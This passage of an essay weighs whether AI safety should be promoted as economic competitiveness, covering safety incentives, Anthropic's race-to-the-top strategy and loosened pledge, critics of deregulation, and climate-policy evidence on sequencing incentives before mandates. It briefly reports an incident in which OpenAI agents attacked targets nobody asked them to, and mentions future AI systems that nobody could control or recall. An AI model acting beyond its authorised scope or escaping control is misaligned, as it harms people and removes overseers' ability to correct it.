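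Aviation shows that safety and commercial success can go together, but not that the market produced the safety, because federal law forbids airlines to carry passengers in uncertified aircraft. Drugs, appliances and vaccines were also subject to mandatory rules. Supporters can reply that they never meant incentives to work alone, and Arbel does call them a complement to regulation. But then the precedents support combining incentives with regulation, and they provide little evidence of how incentives would perform during the "regulatory drought" for which he designed them.

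### Is testing cheap?

If safety costs little, competitiveness is no reason to go without it. Wilson (2024), then at the Center for AI Policy, was early to make this argument in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*. She estimated that a high-quality set of tests before release would cost about $235,000. That is 0.12% of the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini, 0.3% of the estimated $78 million for GPT-4, and about 0.02% of a $1 billion training run. She also argued that tested products would win the trust of American businesses, only 5% of which were using AI at the time.

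The calculation still shows that labs can afford to run tests, but it omits the cost of acting on a bad result. In the earlier example, the two-month delay cost $200 million, about 850 times Wilson's figure for the tests. The tests have also become less conclusive. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. The company supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

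Wilson wanted Congress to require testing and to let companies release only models that passed or had suitable safeguards. She defended this binding limit in the language of beating China.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has tried to put the commercial argument into practice. One of its stated values is to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems (Anthropic, *Making AI systems you can rely on*). Anthropic's chief executive explained in November that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them, rather than hurrying to finish a safe system before someone else finishes an unsafe one (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

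Amodei says that competitors can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them, and that published analyses of risk help the public oversee the industry. His most concrete example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He admits a tension in the strategy, because a company has more influence when it leads the field, but leading also speeds up everyone's progress. Amodei is an interested party, but the recruitment mechanism is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

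The best evidence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, an early set of if-then commitments. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and some companies built comparable filters against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU later drew on the same ideas when they began to require published safety frameworks, which shows that one company's practice can influence law. It is hard to say how many of these policies would have appeared without Anthropic, since governments were pressing companies for commitments in the same months.

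Imitation was slower elsewhere. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Meta published its framework 17 months after Anthropic did. It argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely, which requires a minimum standard for every developer. This matters a great deal for a catastrophic risk. If five labs each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and four of them cut theirs to 0.1%, the total falls from about 5% to 1.4%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth lab.

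A company that leads on safety can also weaken its commitments. Anthropic promised in 2023 to delay development that might be dangerous. According to The Star's *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers* (2026), the company loosened that promise in February and would no longer delay if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. Anthropic said that some safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone in a political climate that put competitiveness and growth first. In exchange, it added public risk reports and safety goals. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomed the reports and preferred honesty about constraints to commitments nobody would keep, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

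Amodei now asks for more than competition can deliver. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground aircraft. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must also slow down. He had been convinced by AI's growing role in building its successors and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He still defends the race to the top, but he wants a law to set minimum standards.

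### What the case takes for granted

Supporters of incentives need to show why a government should use them instead of writing a rule. Arbel answers partly that nobody yet knows what the rule should require. Anthropic's trouble with its own biological tests supports this point. Incentives that improve the tests would also make a later mandate more effective.

He also argues that practices developed now will become the standard of care in negligence law, under which a company is liable if it fails to take the precautions a reasonable company would. Suppose a research credit pays for a cheap, effective test for dangerous capabilities and most labs adopt it. After an accident, a court could find a lab negligent for skipping the test even if no statute mentioned it. An American court went further in a well-known 1932 case about barges lost in a storm, holding tugboat owners liable for not carrying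 working radios even though most tugs didn't have them. So a credit may create a duty simply by making a good precaution available. However, courts enforce the duty only after someone has been harmed and can prove the cause, and a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. A weak certificate could even protect a careless lab, which would cite it as proof of reasonable care.

Arbel's claim that incentives "foreclose nothing" is true of a tax credit on its own, but legislation usually combines such provisions with other measures. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that paired federal AI rules with a three-year block on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress attached such a block to a package of tax credits, the package would foreclose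 a good deal of state regulation. The AI Safety Charter's promise of simpler compliance could have a similar but smaller effect.

### Are the votes still missing?

Arbel's argument that binding rules lack votes was reasonable at the time, at least in Washington. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that safety had yet to gain real traction at the federal level. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone had advised responding to such conditions by proposing policies that also genuinely serve other goals, while drafting stricter ones for when interest returned.

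Even then, regulation had some political support. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a provision to stop states from regulating AI, as Amodei noted when he defended Anthropic's support for California's SB 53. New York and Illinois passed transparency laws too. Incentives had not proved easy to pass. In March 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation pitched its 25% tax credit to Republicans for that year's budget bill (Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025)), but the bill that became law in July didn't contain it. A policy without opponents may also lack committed supporters, and a tax credit needs an act of Congress, just as a ban does. Medals and some procurement preferences don't need one, so they are the more feasible part of Arbel's plan.

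By the summer of 2026, binding proposals had sponsors in both parties. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and assess catastrophic risk. Obernolte promised that it would keep the United States "the global leader in AI" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on another AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). However, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

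Then in November the Democrats won both houses, taking at least seven Senate and more than two dozen House seats from the Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reads the result as support for AI guardrails. The journalist Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but thinks strong legislation is now much more likely. He expects a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models to pass within months.

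Hashim's election-night projection gave the Democrats up to 56 senators and 261 representatives. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two thirds of each house, so the Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition. The premise that binding rules can't get a majority no longer holds, but such rules may still fail to become law before 2029.

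The competitiveness frame could help win those last votes. A Republican who won't vote to restrain American companies might vote for the FRONTIER Act as Obernolte describes it, and the frame would then have helped pass a binding limit. That limit would also change the case for incentives. Arbel designed them for a Congress that wouldn't regulate, but a law that blocks models for failing a safety test needs tests good enough to justify the block, and someone has to pay for the research.

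## The case that competitiveness subordinates AI safety to growth

A law that blocks dangerous models will sometimes cost a country money and market share. Critics of framing AI safety as competitiveness expect a government that values safety for its economic return to back down when that happens. The fullest version of the argument is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law.

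Abiri criticizes the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country should drop or postpone AI safety rules until it has beaten its rivals. Arbel wants to pay for safety rather than postpone it, but his incentives have to appeal to policymakers who hold this belief, so the flaws in their reasoning matter to his case too. According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only if it delivers on its promises of a lasting lead, much faster innovation and greater national security.

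### Three promises

Abiri disputes that a lead in AI will last. People who expect a lasting lead point out that frontier models need data centres costing billions, export controls keep the best chips from rivals, and customers find it hard to switch. But Abiri cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index showing that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times the computing capacity and nearly twelve times the private investment. He explains that models quickly become cheaper to build and run, developers release many of them openly, and researchers take what they know to new employers.

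Those percentages come from a ranking in which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, which is a poor guide to how well a model can hack or do research. But Abiri's conclusion that leads last months rather than years has held up, since the best openly released Chinese models are still only months behind. A lead of a few months may have value, however. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead brought a decisive advantage, and a short lead may matter more now that AI helps to build its successors.

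Abiri argues that good rules often speed up innovation. When Britain's financial regulator let firms test new products under supervision, those firms raised 15% more funding. The median time for US drug approvals fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months by 2012. California's requirement that carmakers sell zero-emission vehicles helped create Tesla, and European AI investment grew 80% in 2024 despite the EU's AI Act.

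Some of these examples say little about frontier AI. American drug reviews sped up after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, so they mainly show the value of a well-funded regulator. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models didn't apply until August 2025, so investment in 2024 can't show what it costs to comply with them. Abiri also reports that a compulsory assessment held back ERNIE-Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, for about six months. He uses the case to show that Chinese companies face rules too, but it also shows that rules can cause long delays. (He adds that most leading Chinese models cleared the process within weeks once the paperwork was standard.)

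O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) make a more modest claim in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. They expect future AI systems to do many compliance tasks cheaply, though they don't deny that reducing risk can slow innovation. Automation would cut the cost of paperwork, but not the income a company loses while it waits for permission to release a finished model.

Abiri's defence of regulation is also a competitiveness argument. It gives a government a reason to keep rules that attract investment, but not rules that drive it away.

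Abiri considers national security over three periods. In the near term, the danger is deception that is easy to produce, such as the fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that briefly moved stock markets in May 2023. The usual remedies are labels that trace a file's origin, disclosure of how platforms rank content, and liability, and all depend on regulation. Within a few years, AI may help many more people make biological weapons, and a country that has stopped testing models will discover this late. In the long term, developers may deploy systems that nobody can control or recall.

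The main counterargument is that democracies must build the most powerful AI first so that authoritarian governments don't decide its values. Abiri answers that the first country to build a system may not keep it to itself. Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and researchers later found a cheap way to strip the safety training from its successor. However, a government that wanted to win could require strict security against theft while dropping every other rule. Abiri argues more persuasively that having no rules is dangerous than that appeals to competitiveness lead to having none.

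### Familiar words, lower thresholds

Safety can also weaken while people keep talking about it. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering without its standards. That vocabulary includes risk tolerance, which is how much risk a society will bear, and risk threshold, the level above which somebody must act. Khlaaf and West start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risks and leave the public's representatives to decide which were acceptable. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the everyday risks people already accept.

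Engineers then work backwards from the threshold. Suppose that pressure in a chemical plant rises dangerously once a year, and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years. The automatic shutdown system may fail no more than 0.02% of the times it is needed, which puts it in the second-strictest of four standard "safety integrity levels". A similar calculation for an AI model might start with 1,000 people a year who seriously try to get its help with a weapon. If its filter stops 99% of them, ten succeed each year. Allowing only one success every ten years would require a filter that failed once in 10,000 attempts, but SB 53 sets no such figure.

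A "safety case" is traditionally a structured, evidence-backed argument that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The threshold for acceptable safety is set first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. Khlaaf and West say that Google DeepMind's safety framework confuses the two by using safety cases to produce the thresholds. They also object to general tests of a model's abilities. Aviation regulators certify a specific aircraft design, not vehicles in general. By the same logic, a high score on a set of puzzles doesn't show that a model is fit to help choose military targets.

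Under the competitiveness frame, officials can count a lead over China as a benefit of using AI in weapons or power grids, and use it to justify a lower safety threshold that lets systems fail more often. Borrowed terms such as "safety case" make this harder to notice, because officials may assume that the system has met the usual standard. Military and civilian standards also influence each other, so a lower threshold in one can spread to the other. Khlaaf and West quote Vice President Vance's 2025 claim that countries would win the AI future by building things such as "reliable power plants", not by "hand-wringing about safety", but power plants are reliable largely because engineers worried about safety.

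Khlaaf and West show that companies use these terms loosely, but not that this led anyone to approve a dangerous system. They point to the Israeli military's use of poorly tested AI to select targets in Gaza, but don't show that the redefined terms contributed to that decision. Failure rates also suit equipment that breaks at random better than they suit a filter whose attackers search for its weak points. Loss of control was also easier to call speculative in April 2025 than it is now, after this year's incident with OpenAI's agents. As a remedy, they propose thresholds set by democratic deliberation, which they estimate could take years or decades.

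### Industrial policy without an agreed goal

The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West work, made a related criticism of American industrial policy in 2024. It argued that the Biden administration had no substantive idea of the public good that its AI spending should serve. Green industrial policy, it said, had a broad coalition with clear objectives, whereas AI policy was based on the assumption that more advanced AI was progress in itself. The institute argued that before a government supports an industry, it should establish that the industry brings benefits the country needs and that those benefits won't appear without help. It doubted that some of the richest companies in the world needed help.

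Arbel's tax credits do better on both counts, since they have a stated purpose and pay for work that labs neglect. But they lack a unit of measurement. The EU can propose that 25% of the steel in certain public purchases be low-carbon because the carbon can be measured. Nobody can yet certify that a lab has cut a model's catastrophic risk by a given percentage, so a safety programme can drift towards growth and nobody can prove that it has.

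Officials first presented the National AI Research Resource, an American plan to give researchers access to computing power, as a counterweight to the concentration of AI in a few companies. According to the AI Now Institute, a 2024 national security memorandum recast it as a competitiveness project. This was a research programme rather than a safety measure, but it shows how easily officials can redirect a budget to a new aim when the old one is vague.

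The contrast with climate policy is less sharp than the institute suggests, since Europe's Industrial Accelerator Act also puts manufacturing ahead of cutting emissions. But independent researchers can measure emissions, so they can tell when a green programme is no longer reducing them.

### How regulation became a barrier to innovation

AI companies didn't always present safety rules as a threat to growth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential. According to the AI Now Institute's 2025 account, he was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. The institute describes a reversal in which governments and companies came to treat regulation as harmful to innovation, and industrial policy as a more suitable role for government.

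In the institute's account, the turning point was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only the largest developers' most advanced models. Much of the technology industry fought it. Eight Democratic members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that they worried about its effect on "the innovation economy of California". Anthropic first opposed the bill, then decided that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

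A year later Newsom signed SB 53, and the difference between the two bills is some of the best evidence for the critics. SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. SB 53 keeps the transparency duties, which cost companies little, but omits that ban, the only duty that could have stopped a launch. But innovation wasn't Newsom's only reason for vetoing SB 1047. In his veto message, he also complained that it ignored smaller models, which might prove just as dangerous.

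In June 2023, European companies including Siemens, Airbus and Renault warned that the AI Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". According to a 2024 chapter on Europe from the AI Now Institute, France, Germany and Italy then tried to replace the Act's planned duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha reportedly lobbied their governments hard for the change. The European Parliament resisted, and the duties became law.

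The European Commission had its own competitiveness argument for the Act, which was that people would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. The institute concludes that the problem is less competitiveness itself than how powerful companies define it. That is a milder verdict than the one it reached on the United States, and the European case supports it. Opponents of the rules appealed to competitiveness and lost, at least while the law was being written. (The EU has since delayed some of its other AI duties.)

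### A government with money at stake

Free-market critics also distrust AI industrial policy, though they want less regulation. *Welcome to the Machine* (Crews 2026), a report for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, responds to an industrial policy plan that OpenAI published in April. Crews objects to the government deploying AI, funding it, and sometimes agreeing to cover its contractors' losses. He sees the same habit in the government's 2025 decision to buy a stake in the chipmaker Intel. In the think tank's press release, *AI Industrial Policy Schemes Create "Misalignment by Design"*, he says that AI will serve political priorities when government becomes "a partner, funder, regulator, and customer simultaneously".

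Crews mostly fears that such a government will control too much, but his account also gives reasons to expect it to regulate its partners leniently. An agency that relies on a model loses the service if a regulator withdraws the model, and a government that owns shares in a developer loses money when a launch is late.

Crews also argues that government involvement weakens private restraints on risk, such as insurance and liability under contracts. In the earlier example, a procurement preference had to be worth $150 million to make the company delay its unsafe model. If the government had agreed to cover the company's losses from a disaster, the preference would have had to be worth $200 million, because the unsafe release would have been more attractive.

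He would end the subsidies, limit the indemnities, and rely on insurers, contracts and competition to contain the risk. This could work for ordinary accidents, but no insurer could pay for a disaster that did $1 trillion of damage, and most of the victims would have no contract with the developer. Government customers don't always favour leniency either, since they can refuse to buy a model that fails a test. Agencies required to both promote and regulate an industry provide a better test of whether promotion weakens regulation.

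### When safety stops paying

These critics share little politically, but they all describe ways another aim can override safety. Their argument, applied to the competitiveness frame, is that a safety measure justified by growth loses that justification if it reduces growth on balance. Suppose a measure reduces growth by *C*, adds *G* through trust or reliability, and prevents expected harm to other people worth *H*. A government concerned only with growth adopts it if *G* is greater than *C*. One that also cares about the harm adopts it if *G* + *H* is greater than *C*. The two disagree when *C* is between *G* and *G* + *H*, a range that can be wide for catastrophic risks because *H* can be very large.

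For the two-month delay, *C* is $200 million and *H* is roughly $1 billion. If the delay improves the company's reputation by $50 million, a growth ministry rejects it and a safety regulator requires it. Supporters of the frame could reply that a growth ministry should count a $1 trillion disaster too, because it would be terrible for growth. In principle they are right, but in 999 cases out of 1,000 the disaster never happens, and the official who ordered the delay can point only to a $200 million loss. Some of the damage might also fall on other countries or come after the next election.

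Formal procedures can make this bias worse. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, wants agencies to quantify how each AI rule would affect American "technological competitiveness". It also wants future AI regulations to have expiry dates and compulsory reviews. Weighing costs and benefits is reasonable, but an agency can estimate the cost of a two-month delay much more easily than the harm the delay prevents. Rules for a fast-changing technology also need updating, but if a rule expires, its defenders have to win the same argument again, perhaps after several uneventful years in which the rule seemed to achieve nothing.

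The problem doesn't affect all safety work. Customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, keeps their data secure and resists attackers who try to hijack it. They have much less reason to pay for these measures:

- delaying a launch while a rival releases a similar model
- abandoning a finished model because nobody can make it safe
- turning away a profitable customer or removing a dangerous ability that customers want
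- monitoring powerful models that a lab uses only for its own research

A company might occasionally profit from a safety measure, for example if it prevents a disaster that would have ruined the company. But the company can't count on that, because most of the benefit goes to others. Anthropic's decision to loosen its promise of delay is consistent with this.

Subsidies can make some of these measures profitable, as the procurement preference did in the example, but they are a poor way to get a company to abandon a model. If the company expects to earn $5 billion from the model, the government would have to offer about that much, and a standing offer of that kind would reward companies for building models too dangerous to release. A ban avoids both the payment and the incentive to build such models.

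The Anthropic case also shows a limit to the critics' argument. The company justified its promise by citing the danger, not growth, yet competition still weakened the promise. Companies tend to abandon costly precautions under any voluntary system, so this failure doesn't show that the competitiveness frame is worse than having no policy. To show that, critics need cases in which appeals to competitiveness defeated a limit that would otherwise have passed. SB 1047 may be one, but Europe's rules for general-purpose models survived similar opposition.

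### Every safety law has needed allies

Defenders of the frame can answer that safety laws seldom pass on moral arguments alone. Commercial self-interest helped to pass the federal meat inspection law, one of America's best-known safety laws. After Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy slaughterhouses in 1906, sales of American meat fell sharply at home and abroad. The large meatpackers came to support federal inspection because a government stamp would bring customers back, and they made sure that taxpayers would pay for the inspections.

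But the law required inspectors to condemn any diseased carcass they found, even if the packer lost money. The economic argument won votes, but protecting meat sales was not part of the inspectors' mandate. This distinction between the words used to sell a policy and the mandate it creates answers much of the critics' case. A bill can promise American leadership in its title and still be a strong safety law, provided that the agency must block any model that fails a safety test, whatever the effect on exports.

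Allies can also defend costly conditions after a law has passed. The AI Now Institute describes unions as a central constituency for the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidised American semiconductor factories. The government required companies that took the money to provide childcare for their workers, and the law included labour protections. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, complained about the requirements, but they stayed in place, partly because an organised group wanted them.

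AI safety has fewer natural allies of this kind. Testing companies would gain from a law requiring tests, and a developer might welcome a delay to a rival's model. But no leading lab profits from a rule that could stop its own best model. Support for that rule would have to come from organizations outside the industry, such as hospitals and banks that an accident would harm, and from voters who want protection even when it slows growth.

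## The case for incentives first and binding limits later

Few in the AI industry would naturally support a rule that could stop a frontier model. Advocates of policy sequencing think a government can create supporters by starting with incentives. It pays for the conduct it wants, which builds up companies that do the work well and cheaply. In time, these companies, their workers and their customers stand to gain from a stricter law, or at least have less to lose from it, and a legislature can pass it.

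Suppose only two companies can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a test takes ten weeks. A law requiring every new model to pass such a test would create a long queue, and developers could reasonably complain. Now suppose a tax credit covers part of the cost of outside tests for five years, and by the end there are twenty testing companies and a test takes two weeks. The same law would then delay launches much less, officials would have seen hundreds of test results, and the twenty testing companies would support it. People who favor incentives first can agree with critics that incentives won't stop the most dangerous launches, because they expect the later law to do that.

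### Carrots before sticks

The best-known evidence comes from a 2015 *Science* article on climate policy by the political scientist Jonas Meckling and colleagues, who summed up the lesson as "Carrots buy sticks". They looked at 54 jurisdictions that had put a price on carbon before 2013. According to Grist, nearly two thirds had first adopted either a guaranteed price for renewable power, like Germany's, or a renewable portfolio standard, which requires a set share of electricity to come from renewable sources. California, for example, supported renewables early, then adopted a portfolio standard, and only later capped emissions.

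In E&E News' *Incentives to use more clean energy work best*, Meckling also suggested that plans for permit markets in Australia and the United States may have failed because strong environmental policies weren't already in place. Australia fits this explanation poorly, because it had required electricity retailers to buy some renewable power since 2001. It adopted a carbon price in 2012, but a new government repealed it two years later.

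A portfolio standard is also a legal requirement, and utilities that miss it usually pay a penalty. Some of the "carrots" were therefore binding limits, although they created a market for a new industry. The finding supports starting with easier policies more than it supports starting with payments.

After the American repeal, *Laying Green Groundwork* (Driscoll, 2025) still recommends that the United States subsidise clean consumption first and tax carbon once people have alternatives.

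### Why the order doesn't prove the cause

Of the 54 jurisdictions with a carbon price, 36 had supported renewables first. This shows an association only if such support was less common in jurisdictions without a carbon price, which the figure leaves out. If there were 100 of those and 66 had supported renewables, about 35% of the jurisdictions with support would have priced carbon, the same share as among those without it. If only 20 of the 100 had supported renewables, the shares would be 64% with support and 18% without it, which would be a strong association.

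Even a strong association between subsidies and later carbon pricing could have another cause. Voters who care about the climate may want both policies, and governments naturally pass the easier one first. A government that already intends to price carbon may also subsidise alternatives beforehand to make the change easier, in which case the planned limit led to the incentive.

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) deal with some of these problems in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, a later working paper from the International Monetary Fund. They used a database of climate policies in the G20 economies and other large emitters. They sorted the policies into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and research funding, and recorded when each country first used each type in each of six sectors. Countries that eventually priced carbon nationally did so after adopting all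 or almost all of the other types. The move from other policies to a carbon price took 5 to 18 years on average.

Linsenmeier and colleagues also compared countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year with countries that hadn't. Of 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector, the adopters had used significantly more. Countries with more policies in place also tended to set a higher carbon price. The two-thirds figure lacks this comparison, which favours sequencing. But as Linsenmeier and colleagues acknowledge, governments may have passed the earlier policies because they were already planning a carbon price.

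Their sample also omits Finland, Poland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark because the policy data for them were incomplete. Those five countries began taxing carbon between 1990 and 1992, before most of the world had much climate policy, so the omission probably makes the sequence look more universal than it was. Efficiency standards and other regulations also tended to come before the carbon price, so the late arrival of carbon pricing doesn't mean that every binding limit comes late.

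### What subsidies did to public opinion

The Inflation Reduction Act allows a better test of causation because it gave a bonus to renewable energy projects in "energy communities", some of which qualified by having both fossil-fuel jobs and unemployment at or above the national average. A company building a solar farm there could claim a tax credit worth 40% of its cost instead of 30%. In *Green Subsidies and Local Transitions*, Balkir (2026) compared these places with others that had similar fossil-fuel employment but lower unemployment, where projects got only the standard credit.

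In 2022, people in both groups supported renewable energy policies about equally. Over the next two years, support for requiring states to use a minimum amount of renewable electricity rose by 5 percentage points in the energy communities relative to the others. Among Republicans, it rose by 10.5 points from a base of about 50%, mainly among the less committed ones. Parents' support rose by about 8 points. Balkir suggests that higher construction wages and more tax revenue for schools explain some of the change.

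This is good evidence that incentives can build support for a mandate, because the survey question in an earlier year specified that the requirement would apply "even if electricity prices increase a little". But support for new limits on carbon emissions and for stricter clean air and water rules didn't change significantly. People came to view the new industry in their area more favorably, along with a law that would bring more of it, without becoming keener on restricting the old industry.

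If AI works the same way, subsidies for testing might build support for compulsory testing but not for a ban on models that fail. The sequence could then stall just before the ban, which is the rule that matters most.

Swiss evidence is less conclusive. *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,511 voters around a referendum in June 2021. Respondents saw pairs of climate packages with randomly varied taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights. Those who said earlier rewards for climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them were more supportive of higher carbon prices, and the link was strongest among conservatives and people who didn't consider climate change a major issue. Support for carbon prices on transport was also higher in places with more electric car charging stations.

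Montfort and colleagues describe these links as correlations. Someone who already cares about emissions is more likely to notice a reward for cutting them and more likely to accept a tax. The referendum result counts against sequencing. Switzerland had paid generators a guaranteed price for renewable power since 2009, yet 51.6% of voters rejected the new law, whose most disputed part was a carbon price on motor fuel. The government went back to subsidies, and in June 2023 a law built around them won 59.1% of the vote.

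### How long limits can wait

Even a sequence that works has a drawback, because limits start later. In *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2026), Luo, Peng and colleagues, including Meckling, used a model of the American economy to estimate the size of that drawback. They compared a path that starts with a carbon price to paths that start with subsidies and reach the same long-term emissions goal. The paths that started with subsidies still needed a carbon price of a similar size.

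The result depends heavily on how long the carbon price is delayed. According to Peng's *What About Emissions?*, if the price arrives within 10 years, it has to be only 11% higher in 2050 than if it had been in place throughout. If it takes 20 years, it may have to be 40% higher, and if the subsidies also stop and start, it has to be 67% higher. Voters who wouldn't accept the original price are unlikely to accept one 67% higher, so Peng expects that a government in that position would probably weaken its goal instead.

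Peng also warns that subsidies make clean energy cheaper without making fossil fuels more expensive, so the fossil-fuel industry remains large and able to resist the later limit. The model estimates the cost of delay, but it doesn't simulate politics, so it can't be used to test whether subsidies make the carbon price easier to pass.

### Sweden replaced a limit with an incentive

Sweden went the other way. It has taxed carbon since 1991 and was long a leader in carbon pricing. More recently it cut taxes on transport fuel, and transport emissions rose. The government also proposed up to $40 billion in state loans and guarantees for ten nuclear reactors, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Complementary but Different*. It expects the reactors to be running by 2045, whereas a fuel tax cut makes driving cheaper immediately.

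The brief argues that Sweden should have used both a carbon price and cheap loans. Fuel makes up more than half the cost of coal power and around 80% of the cost of gas power, so a carbon price raises those costs a lot. Nuclear, wind and solar power cost a lot to build but little to fuel, so cheap loans help them more. A carbon tax could also raise the money for the loans.

Competition between countries helps explain why a government might choose only subsidies. A country that taxes carbon before its neighbours do risks losing factories to them. Generous subsidies attract factories, which puts pressure on rival countries to offer their own. Subsidies can therefore spread without a treaty, which is a real advantage. But a government guided by competitiveness always has a reason to keep offering incentives and put off binding limits. It would face the same temptation with AI if developers could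 move, or threaten to move, to a country with looser rules.

### The American credits lost their protection

In the United States, even the incentives were vulnerable. The theory predicted that companies and workers who benefited from the Inflation Reduction Act would defend it. Investment in building and deploying low-carbon technology was 71% higher in the two years after the law than in the two years before, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments*. Many of the new projects were in Republican districts, and in August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked the Speaker not to repeal all the credits.

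In July 2025, Congress cut them back anyway, and only two House Republicans voted against the final bill. According to the research firm Rhodium Group, the cuts put economic pressure on clean technology factories that were already operating and represented nearly $150 billion of investment.

The beneficiaries did save some of the credits. The Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) explains that early proposals would have abolished the credits completely, but Republicans in Congress preserved many of them. Nuclear power, geothermal energy and battery manufacturing kept their support into the 2030s. Electric car buyers lost theirs, as did wind and solar projects, unless the projects started construction by July 2026 or would be running by the end of 2027. Wind and solar were large, established industries, so size alone didn't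 protect them. Companies cancelled $57 billion of planned clean investment in 2025, equal to 41% of what they announced that year. In 2023, the share was 5%.

The credits' popularity also made them expensive, and therefore a larger target for a Congress looking for savings. In December 2022, congressional estimators expected them to cost about $80 billion over five years, but later raised the estimate to roughly four times that. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) had warned that subsidies become harder to afford as the industry and its interest groups grow.

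Partisanship also mattered. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026), a report from an energy policy centre at MIT, says that passing the credits turned many leading Republicans against clean energy and even against new power lines. The credits were meant to build a coalition, but they also helped create opposition. Any AI safety credit that one party passes alone could have the same effect.

In this case the incentives lasted better than the limits, so the repeal is not an argument for starting with limits. Most of the credits survived in some form, while the Trump administration moved to repeal both the Biden administration's rules for power plants and the legal finding on which federal greenhouse gas regulation depends.

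### What the 74% figure measures

Bermel, a visiting fellow at Columbia University's energy centre, compared a simulation of the power sector under current policy with one in which the Inflation Reduction Act and the power plant rules remained in force. Averaged over 2025 to 2035, the sector had 74% as much new clean capacity under current policy as under the old policy. This widely reported estimate makes the damage from the 2025 law look modest. Semafor attributed the figure to Columbia and described it as the share of "planned" new clean energy capacity that the law preserved, but Bermel didn't count planned projects.

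"New" here means added since 2021, so the count includes several years of construction before the law changed. That capacity appears in both simulations, which raises the share. Bermel acknowledges that a 2025 baseline would lower the share.

The gap between the two policies also widens over the decade, which the average doesn't show. By 2035 the clean fleet reaches about 2.4 times its starting size under current policy and 3.3 times under the old one. If the starting year is 2021, the additions are 1.4 and 2.3 times the original fleet, so current policy still adds 61% of the capacity the old one would have added by 2035. If the fleet had already grown by 40% before 2025, the later additions would be 1.0 and 1.9 times the original fleet, and the share would fall to 53%. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Budget Bill Upends Critical Federal Energy Policies* gives a much gloomier estimate,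 that renewable deployment will fall by 57 to 62% over ten years.

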